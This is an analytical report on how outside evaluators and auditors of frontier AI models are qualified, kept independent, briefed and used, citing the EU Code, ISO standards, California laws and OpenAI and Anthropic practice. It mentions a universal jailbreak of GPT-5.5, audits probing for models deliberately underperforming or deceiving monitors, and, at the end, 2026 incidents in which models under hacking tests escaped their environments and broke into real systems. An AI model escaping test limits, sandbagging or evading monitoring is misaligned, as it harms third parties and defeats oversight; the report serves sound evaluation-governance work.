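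Any good statistician could estimate the correlation from the data in a day. If the company employs one with no stake in the release, it doesn't need an outsider. Otherwise it can send a table of 500 ones and zeros to a university statistician, who doesn't need to know that the data concern hacking or even AI. This involves hardly any delay or disclosure risk, so the company doesn't need to weigh the pros and cons in detail.

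### Whether a review is worth its cost

The security review is a closer call. Every number in the table below is invented. The company estimates a 3% chance of a serious theft this year through a flaw its staff have missed. Reviewers would find the flaw in time in 60% of those cases. A theft would cost $500 million, including the harm to people outside the company. The review would delay the launch by two weeks and carry a 0.5% chance of causing a damaging leak.

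| Item | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss avoided | 3% × 60% × $500 million | +$9.0 million |
| Reviewers' fee | | −$0.4 million |
| Delay | 2 weeks × $2 million | −$4.0 million |
| Disclosure | 0.5% × $300 million | −$1.5 million |
| **Net benefit** | | **+$3.1 million** |

The review is worthwhile if the chance of such a theft is above about 2%. A confident security team that put the chance at 1% would calculate a net loss of $2.9 million and cancel the review, so the team under review should not supply this estimate.

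The result also depends on whose losses count. If the company would bear only 30% of the cost of a theft or leak, and ignored the rest, the expected benefit would fall to $2.7 million, below the costs of about $4.9 million. The company would then rationally skip a review that was good for society, which is the best argument for compulsory triggers.

Most of the cost comes from delay, which a company can often avoid by having the reviewers work while the model is still training. This raises the net benefit to $7.1 million, and even a company that ignores other people's losses then has a net gain of about $1.9 million. Developers who complain that outside reviews delay launches may be starting the reviews too late.

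I would not put much weight on a calculation like this for an epidemic or a nuclear attack, where both the probability and the loss are almost unknown.

 Small changes to either would reverse the answer.

### Hiring specialists or engaging them

One view is that developers should avoid most of these problems by employing specialists permanently. An employee learns how models fail, which took Anthropic's biosecurity experts 100 hours or more, and can help design tests as well as judge the results. Employees also see everything without a new contract each time. They can be cheaper too. A chemical weapons specialist on $265,000, the middle of Anthropic's advertised range, might cost about $345,000 a year with overheads of 30%. If a consultant charged $3,000 a day (an invented rate, like the overheads), hiring would be cheaper for anything over 115 days a year.

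In-house teams can also become as skilled as outsiders. Anthropic aimed to find jailbreaks of its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as its hundreds of bug-bounty participants combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it reached this goal in October 2026 with an automated system, after a comparison with bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. If that is right, the company needs outsiders less to find this kind of flaw. But Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and announced the success itself, so the public has to rely on the company's own account.

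The main objection to relying on employees is that, however capable and honest they are, they can't give the public an independent account of their employer. Anthropic accepts this. It wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything relevant, because some of the information would help attackers or competitors. Its solution is to show the information to outside evaluators, who then publish their evidence and conclusions.

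In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR researchers company computers, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The researchers have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks.

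The comparison makes METR seem a little more independent than it is. A bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, who have legal authority, whereas Anthropic selected METR and invited it in. According to NDTV, experts worry about independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. Still, METR can publish findings that Anthropic dislikes, which no employee can safely do. Anthropic would have lost that benefit by hiring the same six people.

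A company has most reason to hire permanent staff for knowledge it needs with every new model. A frontier developer has to assess the risks of CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation each time, so it should have permanent staff who understand each of them. Without such staff, it can't write a sensible brief for outside experts or judge their work. Hiring people for a limited time makes more sense when the company needs rare skills or classified knowledge, or is suddenly short of staff.

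Public accountability is a separate need that a company can't meet by hiring. Even a developer that employed the world's best virologists would need an outsider to check its claims about biological weapons, and its virologists would be the right people to answer the outsider's questions.

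## How outside evaluators and auditors are qualified

When signatories of the EU Code engage independent external evaluators, the evaluators must be "adequately qualified". In Appendix 3.5, Samwald and colleagues list what an evaluator needs in order to count as qualified:

- significant domain expertise for the risk in question, together with technical skill and experience in conducting model evaluations;
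- appropriate information security protocols, both internal and external;
- an agreement to protect commercially confidential information, if the evaluator needs access to any.

Outside evaluators formally face a stricter rule than the developer's own staff. They must have both knowledge of the harm and experience of testing models, whereas the qualifications for internal teams are only indicative. But Samwald and colleagues don't define "significant" or "experienced", and they mention no degree, publication or number of years. A small firm that has tested three models could therefore qualify even if it tested them badly. The developer may also accept the evaluator's own assurance that it has enough staff.

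Under the Code's separate test of independence, an evaluator cannot depend on the developer, its subsidiaries or its associates financially, operationally or for management. The test also calls for contract terms and conflict-of-interest policies that leave the evaluator free to reach its own conclusions.

Read literally, Measure 7.4 requires the explanation in the Model Report to cover only the three listed items, so a developer could fully justify its choice of evaluator without saying who pays the evaluator. The developer must also provide any available reports from the evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, and the evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. The AI Office will probably learn more about an evaluator's competence from these reports than from the explanation.

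### An expert evaluator with one large client

Suppose a biosecurity laboratory has 14 staff, including virologists who have grown viruses and engineers who have tested five frontier models. It has good security and has signed a confidentiality agreement. Its annual income is $4 million, and $2.6 million of that (65%) comes from the developer whose new model it is about to test.

The laboratory easily meets all three requirements in Appendix 3.5, but on any ordinary reading it fails the test of independence, because it would probably have to dismiss most of its staff if the developer went elsewhere. The laboratory's director knows this without being threatened. Even a contract that guarantees payment whatever the findings, and gives the laboratory the right to publish them, can't easily ensure that the developer will hire the laboratory again.

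The Code does not specify how much income from one client is too much. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues note in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that other professions typically use a benchmark of 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. At 15%, the laboratory could accept at most $600,000 of its $4 million from this developer. A firm whose clients all paid the same amount would need at least seven clients, which is hard in an industry this small. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) lists six companies whose executives signed the White House Accord in September 2026. An evaluator that worked only for those six, and equally for each, would still get about 17% of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues recognize this difficulty and suggest that frontier AI may need a higher threshold, or that audit firms could also serve other AI companies.

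A fixed percentage is also a rather crude measure of independence because it ignores the evaluator's reserves. An evaluator that gets 30% of its income from one developer but has two years' costs in the bank can risk offending that developer, while one that gets 15% and has no reserves may not be able to. The AI Office could ask how long the evaluator could keep operating if it lost the client.

Operational dependence is harder to interpret, because every evaluator relies on the developer for access to the model. Researchers who work inside the company, as METR's now do at Anthropic, also rely on its computers and offices. If this disqualified them, the Code would rule out some of the best-informed evaluators. A more sensible test seems to be whether the developer can stop an evaluator from reaching or publishing a conclusion, although a developer that can refuse access to its next model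 always has some influence.

The developer in the example can still use the laboratory as an outside expert to help its own evaluation team, but it then needs somebody else for the independent test. Adding an independent accounting firm to the contract wouldn't solve the problem, because the laboratory would still make every judgement about biology.

### Auditors of management systems

Certification has much more precise entry requirements. ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), known as ISO/IEC 42006, covers the bodies that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and the auditors they use. Each auditor must have:

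- professional education or training equivalent to university level;
- at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI systems;
- at least 24 hours of training that includes audits of AI management systems and how to manage an audit;
- experience of at least ten audit days or three full management system audits within the past five years, gained under a more experienced auditor.

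An audit team leader must also have taken an active part in every stage of at least three audits. These should be audits of AI management systems, but until the end of 2027 audits of information security systems can count instead, so someone who has never audited an AI management system could lead an audit of a frontier developer.

The rules on conflicts of interest are stricter. A certification body may not advise its clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, or carry out their internal audits, even under another name. It also can't outsource its audits to another organisation, though it may use individual external auditors and technical experts. For example, it could bring in a virologist for a few days but couldn't have a specialist laboratory assess the biology.

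These qualifications make someone competent to audit a management system, which is a different job from testing a model. Suppose a developer's test software marks refusals as wrong answers, so that a dangerous model looks harmless. The certification auditor finds that the company has a procedure for evaluations, that the right person approved the results, and that staff dealt with the problems they recorded, so the company gets its certificate. The auditor had no reason to run the model or read 200 of its failed attempts, and 24 hours of training would not have taught them how.

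An excellent evaluator would find the fault in the software but might not know how to do an audit, which can involve choosing a sample of decisions from a company with thousands of employees or tracing an incident back to the procedure that failed. ISO/IEC expects audit teams to be able to trace incidents in this way. It also requires certificates to state that they don't authorise the labelling of products, so a developer can't properly use one to claim that a model is safe.

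AIUC-1, a newer standard for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks such as customer service with some autonomy), divides the work between both kinds of specialist. An accredited auditor reviews the agent's code, settings and logs, while the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company runs thousands of hostile prompts against it. The accounting firm Sensiba (2026) became fully accredited after the Underwriting Company watched it carry out a real audit, which is better evidence of competence than a count of training hours. However, the Underwriting Company launched the standard, accredits the auditors and runs the tests, so nobody outside the scheme checks whether it does any of this well.

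### Four levels of audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* contains the most detailed proposal for auditing the most advanced models. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to use non-public information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security and compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. They propose four "AI Assurance Levels" because audits differ greatly in depth. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

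| Level | Length and rough cost | Who audits | What the audit could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | One evaluation organisation or a small team | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Accredited organisations, with specialist subcontractors where necessary | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
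| 3, high | Several years; possibly several million dollars a year | Several accredited auditors, paid by somebody other than the developer | Deception that compromises the monitoring equipment or involves several parties |
| 4, very high | Continuous; possibly several million dollars a year | Lead auditors and subcontractors, probably with government involvement | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

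In January 2026 they considered level 1 the best that existed. They recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible.

Auditors need more competence at each level. At level 1, they rely mostly on the company's own account of how it works, so they need little skill beyond testing models. At level 2, they repeat some of the company's evaluations, look for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming, and interview staff about how decisions are really made. METR's access at Anthropic since October 2026 looks closer to level 2 than to level 1. But METR could not fully meet the level 2 description, which calls for accredited organisations, because no accreditation scheme for auditors of frontier developers seems to exist.

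Hardly any organisation has all the necessary skills. Brundage and colleagues therefore want a lead auditor to take responsibility for the whole audit and subcontract parts of it, for example to biosecurity specialists. ISO/IEC forbids such outsourcing in certification. The ban makes it clear who is responsible, but applying it to frontier developers would probably make a serious audit impossible, because no single firm employs enough virologists, security engineers and machine-learning researchers.

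Conflicts of interest are also harder to avoid than in older professions, because many AI experts own shares in the companies they would audit. Under the proposal, lead auditors could hold no direct stake in the company, while other team members would only have to disclose theirs. Recent employees of a developer could work on a narrow technical question but could not lead the audit. An unscrupulous firm could exploit this by naming a respectable lead auditor and letting a conflicted subcontractor do all the work. Brundage and colleagues suggest requiring lead auditors to sign the findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

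Many of the people who wrote the proposal work for organisations that would benefit from it, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which test models. Brundage's institute, AVERI, doesn't depend on audit fees, but its funders include the AI Underwriting Company and employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. These interests are a reason to be a little sceptical of the claim that the world urgently needs more audits, though they don't make the proposal wrong. They give less reason to doubt the technical detail, which only people who do this work could have written.

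### Accreditation and liability

The proposed accreditation programme would start with a basic certificate in AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Individuals could then add endorsements in specialities such as biosecurity or capability evaluation. Firms would qualify through their certified staff and quality-management systems. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work on an audit, so newcomers could learn and auditors could still draw on unconventional experts.

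Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, the American audit regulator. It would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. One inspection method they mention is having another auditor repeat an audit with the same access. This would be expensive, but it is the most convincing check in the proposal because it tests the auditor's findings rather than their knowledge.

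Good auditors may refuse the work if a lawsuit could ruin them. Suppose an auditor charges $600,000 and publishes an honest but damaging report, and the value of a $500 billion developer then falls by 1%. The developer's shareholders have lost $5 billion, more than 8,000 times the fee. Even a weak lawsuit for a small part of that sum could bankrupt a small non-profit. The firms most willing to take this risk might be those that never intend to publish anything damaging.

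A proposed "safe harbour" would legally protect auditors who act in good faith and follow established practices. If it is too broad, it may leave neither the developer nor the auditor liable when an audit misses something and people are hurt. ISO/IEC instead requires certification bodies to have insurance, or an equivalent, in proportion to their clients' annual revenue. That works when the clients are ordinary companies, but a small evaluator could hardly insure itself in proportion to a frontier developer's revenue.

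I would protect auditors fully against claims by the company they criticised, but only partly against claims by people harmed after a careless audit. The risk of losing the client already discourages auditors from reporting problems, so they shouldn't also have to fear being sued by that client. Liability to people harmed of up to, for example, ten times the audit fee would give auditors a reason to look harder for problems without ruining many firms.

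### What British safety assessors have to show

Britain has had a similar profession for decades. Independent safety assessors judge whether the safety requirements for a system, such as railway signalling, are adequate and whether the system meets them. The ISA Working Group's *Competency Framework for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2013) groups the requirements for assessors into technical skills, knowledge of the field and its rules, and behaviour. The behavioural requirements include resisting inappropriate influence and recognising when one's own independence is being compromised. Neither Appendix 3.5 nor ISO/IEC's criteria for selecting auditors include an equivalent. Such requirements matter because a biosecurity expert could meet every technical requirement and still give way when a client complains about a draft.

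Assessors justify their competence in writing, and a buyer can check the justification against records or in an interview. The buyer must be competent to judge it and should get advice if necessary. The working group also wants stricter checks when a design is new or a failure would be more serious, and both conditions apply to frontier AI.

The ISA Working Group's *Code of Practice for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2012) distinguishes assessing from advising. Assessors may explain what a standard means or describe good practice in general, but recommending a particular design or safeguard could compromise their independence, because they would later be assessing their own advice.

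Several AI evaluators are close to the line between helping a developer and assessing its work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements that OpenAI announced in November 2026 with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire's researchers will analyse models during training to help with debugging and alignment, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. This may well make the models safer, but a British safety assessor who gave a signalling company the same kind of help would probably not be allowed to assess the result. METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which is much closer to independent assessment, so describing all four firms as independent evaluators hides a difference between their roles.

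British assessors have to obtain specialist support whenever they lack a necessary skill. If none is available, the next best option is to disclose the gap. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) argue in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* that an audit should state the scope and limits of its judgement. They are writing about robustness, meaning whether an AI system keeps working acceptably when conditions change, but the principle also applies to missing expertise. For example, a biology evaluation team made up entirely of virologists should state that nobody assessed the model's advice about bacteria such as anthrax. The people deciding whether to release the model would then read "we found no serious risk from viruses" instead of the much broader "we found no serious biological risk".

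Owotogbe and colleagues derived 43 audit requirements from 74 publications and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. About 81% of the ratings expressed agreement, and practitioners' comments led to a 44th requirement, on components and services from outside suppliers. But the practitioners strongly supported 41 of the 43, so the survey is little help in deciding which requirements matter most. Nobody has yet tested whether following them improves audits.

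### Registration in California

In September 2026 California became the first American state to regulate who may audit AI. Under AB 1405, nobody in California may offer, sell or conduct certain AI audits without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. The rule starts in January 2029, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, although the governor later ordered the agency to meet some of the deadlines about a year early. The requirement covers audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so an organisation that only tests what a model can do might not have to register.

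To register, auditors list any certifications they hold, the laws they audit against and the services they offer, and submit a standard operating procedure that refers to recognised standards. They don't appear to need any particular qualification, so registration would be little evidence of competence. It would still show who is doing the work and make it easier to find an auditor after a bad audit.

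The independence rules are more demanding. Auditors may not:

- conduct an audit if they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity;
- evaluate their own earlier work;
- assign anyone who was materially responsible for the subject of the audit at the same company within the previous 12 months.

The biosecurity laboratory that earned 65% of its income from one developer would very likely fail the first of these rules. But every auditor paid by its client has some interest in keeping that client, so a court or the agency will have to decide how much interest is too much. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, has pointed out this conflict, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

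The companion law, SB 813, covers auditors' competence and lets the agency designate some auditors as "independent verification organizations". Senator Jerry McNerney's office says that the scheme is voluntary and that these organisations will have to show appropriate expertise, use credible methods and remain independent of those they assess. The text is only 1,669 words long in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), so the agency will probably have to decide what counts as appropriate expertise.

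Neither law requires a developer to have an audit. Mondaq reports that an audit can help a company reduce its legal liability for harm. This gives companies a reason to want an audit, but also to prefer an auditor who finds no problems. A group of experts is due to advise the governor in November 2026 on standards for an adequate audit and on requiring evaluators inside the leading companies.

### The White House Accord and the British plan

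The White House Accord is much vaguer than the Californian laws. Its signatories pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", but the accord does not seem to define independence or set a standard of competence. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), questions about funding, access and reporting also remain open. A signatory could keep its pledge with a level 1 audit by a firm it chose itself.

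How well an evaluator can do the job also depends partly on whether the developer's staff will talk, because even a very good evaluator will miss things that frightened employees would otherwise have mentioned. CNBC reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

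The British government has preferred to develop a profession before regulating it. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* of September 2025, it planned to bring together interested organisations to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for people who assess AI. These could later support professional certification. Safety assessors also had guidance before most of them had any formal certificate. This order is sensible, but too slow to help with models released in the next year or two.

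### How many qualified bodies exist

Nobody publishes a list of organisations that can competently test or audit a frontier developer. CNBC describes "a handful of small third-party groups", most of them non-profits, and names METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Sensiba calls itself one of "only a few" firms accredited for AIUC-1. The British government estimated in 2024 that 524 firms in the country supplied AI assurance, 84 of them specialists. Most of these probably help ordinary companies comply with rules or check their systems for bias, and few could bring out a frontier model's full ability in virology.

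Companies also tend to use the same evaluators. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a blind spot in its methods could affect the outside assessment of two leading companies. By OpenAI's description, its four evaluators mostly examine whether models behave as intended and whether the company would notice if they didn't. None of this work seems to require a chemist or a virologist.

A rough calculation suggests that outside testing does not need very many people. Suppose that six developers each release three models a year, and that each model needs an outside test for each of the four risks in the EU Code, which makes 72 tests. If three people work on each test for 20 working days, the Code's usual minimum, the whole industry needs 4,320 days of work a year, or about 20 full-time people.

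However, those 20 people aren't interchangeable. Each risk would have about five specialists, and two developers testing models at the same time would need six. Deeper audits would require many more people, as would a rule against evaluators depending heavily on one client. The shortage is therefore mainly of specialists who are free at the right time and have no disqualifying ties, and adding many general AI auditors would do little to relieve it.

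### Strict or loose criteria

Strict criteria for qualifying auditors could leave many models without an audit, while loose ones would let weak auditors approve models they don't understand. In an invented example, 30 models a year each have one serious fault, and 20 audit firms can each examine two models. Eight of the firms are good and find the fault 80% of the time. The other 12 are weak and find it 20% of the time. Strict criteria admit six of the good firms and, by mistake, one weak one. Loose criteria admit all 20.

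| | Strict criteria | Loose criteria, work shared evenly | Loose criteria, developers choose weak firms first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 14 | 30 | 30 |
| Faults found | 10 | 13 | 10 |
| Faulty models with a clean report | 4 | 17 | 20 |
| Models with no audit | 16 | 0 | 0 |

If the work is shared evenly, auditors qualified under loose criteria find slightly more faults than those qualified under strict criteria, but they also produce 17 misleading reports instead of four. Regulators and insurers can see when a model has not been audited, but a clean report may persuade them to stop asking questions. If developers can choose their auditors and prefer lenient ones, auditors qualified under loose criteria find no more faults than those qualified under strict criteria and produce even more misleading reports.

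How strict the criteria for auditors should be therefore depends largely on who chooses the auditor. If an oversight body assigned auditors to developers, it could admit more firms with less risk, because developers couldn't steer the work to the weakest. It could also repeat a few audits each year and drop firms that had missed obvious faults. While developers choose their own auditors, as they do now, strict criteria seem safer.

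The objection that the field is too young to have good fixed credentials applies to outside firms as well as internal teams. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who helped write the EU Code, told NPR that evaluations become less accurate as AI systems become more complex. Even an exam in today's methods could therefore make those who pass look better qualified than they are.

A practical test avoids most of this problem. An accreditation body could adapt for firms the planted-fault test used for individual evaluators, or give each firm a model trained to hide an ability. The body would regularly need new tests and have to keep them secret, but that would cost far less than repeating whole audits.

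Of the strict requirements for auditors, independence rules are the most likely to shrink the supply, because many specialists have worked for a developer or own shares in one. Brundage and colleagues propose strict rules for the person who signs the report and lighter ones for someone who answers a single technical question. They also suggest training academic researchers as auditors. A university virologist with no shares in an AI company would need to learn how models fail, but that is probably quicker than teaching virology to a machine-learning researcher.

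## How outside work is specified, supervised and used

Even a well-qualified evaluator can produce a useless result if the developer asks the wrong question, allows too little time or never shows the report to the person who decides. Suppose a developer hires an independent biosecurity laboratory to test its new model. The laboratory will give the model 400 descriptions of failed virus cultures and judge whether its advice would help. The developer has decided to add safeguards before release if more than 60% of the answers would help.

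*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives an unusually full account of how OpenAI has organised and used outside red-teaming since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. Most of the steps are the same as in an independent evaluation, but this work is not independent, because OpenAI recruits the testers and decides what to do about their findings.

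### The question, the people and the checks

The question "Is the model safe in biology?" is too broad to answer in a month. OpenAI begins with the ways a model could cause harm and ideally writes a hypothesis for each area of testing that answers "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" The invented company's hypothesis might be that the model would help someone with no laboratory training to rescue a failed culture.

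OpenAI's staff usually set the first priorities, because they know the model and have seen the early results. Outside testers then broaden or sharpen them. This is sensible, but a developer can also get a reassuring answer by keeping the testers' brief narrow. If the brief covers only written questions, for example, the testers won't find out whether the model gives beginners much better advice when they send a photograph. The testers should be free to spend perhaps a fifth of their time on whatever they choose, and their report should list anything the developer didn't let them examine.

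The choice of outside experts depends on the product. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized natural science, hacking and the model's ability to act on its own, whereas for the image generator DALL-E 3 it was more concerned with misinformation and bias.

Conflict checks usually concern money, but Ahmad and colleagues mention that testers often have research or business interests and see a model before their competitors do. A virologist about to start a company selling AI laboratory software would gain a lot from a month with an unreleased model. The developer can ask testers to declare such plans and promise not to use what they learn until the model launches.

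According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers all its outside assessors money or free use of its models as compensation, which some decline, and never makes payment depend on the result. A contract that covers the next three models, with no right to cancel over an unwelcome finding, would also make assessors worry less about whether they will be hired again.

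The company and the laboratory should vet each other's security. The company needs to know how the laboratory stores its records and which staff can read them. The laboratory needs to know whether the company will keep its test questions, because training the next model on them would ruin the test. Under Appendix 3.5 of the EU Code (Samwald and colleagues), signatories promise not to store or analyse evaluators' inputs to a model, or the model's outputs, without express permission.

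### Access and time

Appendix 3.4 lists the resources that evaluation teams should have, and Appendix 3.5 extends them to outside evaluators:

- access to the model, including, where appropriate, its internal calculations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards;
- information such as the model's standing instructions, relevant training data, test sets and earlier results;
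- enough computing power for long runs and repeats, enough staff, and engineering support to find the software bugs and refusals that make scores too low;
- enough time to design, debug, run and analyse the tests, for which at least 20 business days is appropriate in most cases.

Twenty days is a tight schedule. The laboratory's two markers can each mark 40 answers a day, so each needs ten days to mark all 400. That leaves ten days for setting up, elicitation, analysis and writing. If the company replaces the model on day 12, there won't be time to mark a new set of answers.

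Choosing which version of a model to test involves a similar difficulty. Testing an early version without safeguards shows developers the underlying risk while they can still act on it, but Ahmad and colleagues warn that the results may be out of date by launch and that a partly trained model may not show its full ability. A late version is closer to the product, but testing it leaves little time to fix problems.

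OpenAI dealt with this for its o3 model by giving outside assessors both early versions and the final candidates for launch, according to its response to a Future of Life Institute survey (2025). For GPT-5, OpenAI reports giving testers early versions and some of its own results. Those working on biology and hacking tried the model with and without safeguards, and several other organisations could read the model's reasoning. This covers much of the list in Appendix 3.4. But OpenAI's account doesn't mention training data or how many days the testers had, so their time can't be compared with the Code's 20 days.

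Late changes to a model's safeguards can leave outside evaluators without time to test them. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) needed six hours of expert red teaming to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.5. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own outside red-teamers had confirmed this for the serious jailbreaks they knew of. AISI's work probably made the model safer, but it could not properly test the final configuration, so the public had no independent check on the safeguards OpenAI launched. A developer can avoid this by booking the evaluators for another week after the last planned change and being willing to delay the launch if that week slips.

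Sometimes a developer has good reason to ask outsiders to review its tests rather than run them. Before releasing gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI trained versions of it to be as dangerous as possible. Few outside organisations have the equipment to repeat this, so assessors reviewed OpenAI's methods and results over several weeks. They could criticise the experiments, but they depended on OpenAI for all the data.

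### Briefing and testing

OpenAI's instructions to red-teamers describe the model, its safeguards, the areas to focus on and how to record findings. When OpenAI is looking for unknown risks, it keeps the instructions loose. For more structured tests, it may specify the threats and the format of the results.

The laboratory should run all 400 questions automatically through a direct software connection to the model and use the results for the score. Testers should also spend at least a few hours with the ordinary product to see what a real beginner would experience.

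Testers record each prompt and answer, the type of risk, how serious it is and the reason for that rating. The reason is essential because one virologist may rate a risk "high" because the advice would work, and another merely because the subject sounds alarming. Good records also remain useful after the engagement. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts like the red-teamers' and used the enlarged set as an automatic test.

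Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that outside testing is expensive and that its results describe one version of a model at one time. They also warn that spending days on violent or hateful material can harm testers, who should have fair pay, mental health support and a clear warning beforehand. As models improve, testers need to know more to recognise a dangerous answer.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge contained

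The laboratory's work creates new dangers. It may discover a jailbreak that nobody else knows, and its markers will write notes on which of the model's answers are correct. Those notes could be worse than the answers themselves, because beginners are bad at telling good advice from bad. Ahmad and colleagues recommend strict access rules and responsible disclosure. In practice, this means giving each person only what the task requires:

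| Person | Needs | Can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists marking the answers | Questions and answers | The jailbreak |
| Specialist who gets past refusals | Refusals, and whether an answer was useful | The virologists' reasons |
| Security engineer | Network records | Questions and answers |
| Executive deciding on release | Score, uncertainty, the kind of help the model gives, what nobody tested | The advice itself |
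| Public | Conclusion, outline of the method, a statement of what is missing | The jailbreak, the answers and the notes |

If the laboratory stores the jailbreak and the markers' notes separately, a thief who steals one file gets much less than half the value. But a company can also use secrecy to hide an embarrassing result, so at least one senior person at the laboratory should see everything and be free to tell the public whether the withheld parts would change the conclusion.

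### Reports, disagreements and the release

The laboratory finds that 248 of the 400 answers (62%) are useful, with a 95% confidence interval from about 57% to 67%. The company's own biologists judge 220 of the same answers (55%) useful. The limit is 60%, so whether the company has to add safeguards depends on which figure is used. Averaging the two would be wrong, because the model would pass at 58.5% without anyone having found out who was right. The two teams should go through the disputed answers together. If they still disagree, both figures and the reasons for each should go to the person who decides, preferably with a rule, fixed beforehand, that the higher figure counts.

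Ahmad and colleagues write little about disagreements. They accept that OpenAI and its testers may disagree about what behaviour is acceptable, but OpenAI decides whether a finding breaks an existing policy or calls for a new one. This arrangement worked well when red-teamers found that GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice by accident, since OpenAI had no reason to want that. The arrangement is less reassuring when a finding would delay a launch. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that red teaming also needs thresholds set by outsiders and some accountability for what testers find.

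OpenAI did better with gpt-oss, publishing which of the assessors' recommendations it had adopted and why it rejected the others. Anthropic has gone further by letting a critic publish a review that readers can compare with the company's own report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that one part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey about how people used the model had a small sample and imprecise questions. METR's claim was that Anthropic hadn't shown the risk to be low, not that the risk was high.

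Contracts often limit what outside evaluators can publish. Contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025 require evaluators to submit research publications for written approval and treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. If a developer finds a model dangerous in testing and decides not to release it, the evaluators may therefore be unable to publish what they found. OpenAI says that it reviews reports for confidentiality and accuracy. Several critical organisations have published after such a review, but readers can't tell how many other reports, if any, went unpublished.

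For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR wrote private reports for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but none had editorial control.

A report can also be published in full and still not affect the decision. The laboratory writes that the model is probably over the limit and that nobody has tested the final safeguards. The head of evaluations summarises this as "slightly higher than our own estimate". The head of product then tells the chief executive that the outside results were "broadly in line with ours". Neither summary is exactly false, but both leave out the limit and the untested safeguards. To prevent this, the laboratory should send a one-page summary directly to the person deciding on the release, who should reply in writing with the decision and the reasons.

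### The test incidents of 2026

In 2026, several developers learned that their models had broken into real organisations' systems while outside testers were measuring the models' hacking ability. The models should have attacked only simulated targets.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the most detailed account. The contractor Irregular ran the test environment, and Anthropic wrote instructions telling the model that it had no internet access, when in fact it did. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and says that neither knew about the open connection. The earliest incident was in April.

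Nobody noticed the incidents until July. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a different test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. On 23 July, Anthropic started searching its own records and stopped all its hacking tests. By 24 July it had found all three incidents, and on 27 July it told Irregular and the affected organisations. According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular told OpenAI about a similar breach by OpenAI's models on 29 July. OpenAI probably learned of this breach only because it had disclosed the one at Hugging Face.

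| Tests | Internet connection | Who noticed | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, in Irregular's environment | Open by mistake | Anthropic, up to three months later | Anthropic stopped its tests and promised continuous monitoring and stricter checks on suppliers |
| OpenAI's models, in Irregular's environment | Open by mistake | Irregular, which told OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic | Irregular paused the tests and added safeguards; OpenAI promised to review its approach to outside testing |
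| Models from OpenAI and another developer, tested by AISI | Open on purpose | AISI's security monitoring, within three days | AISI stopped the related tests and contained the activity about an hour after detecting it |

AISI made a different mistake from Irregular. It wanted the models to work under realistic conditions and told them which networks they could attack, but not what they could do on the open internet. Its monitoring was much better than Irregular's, but it did not inform OpenAI until 3 August, six days after discovering the problem.

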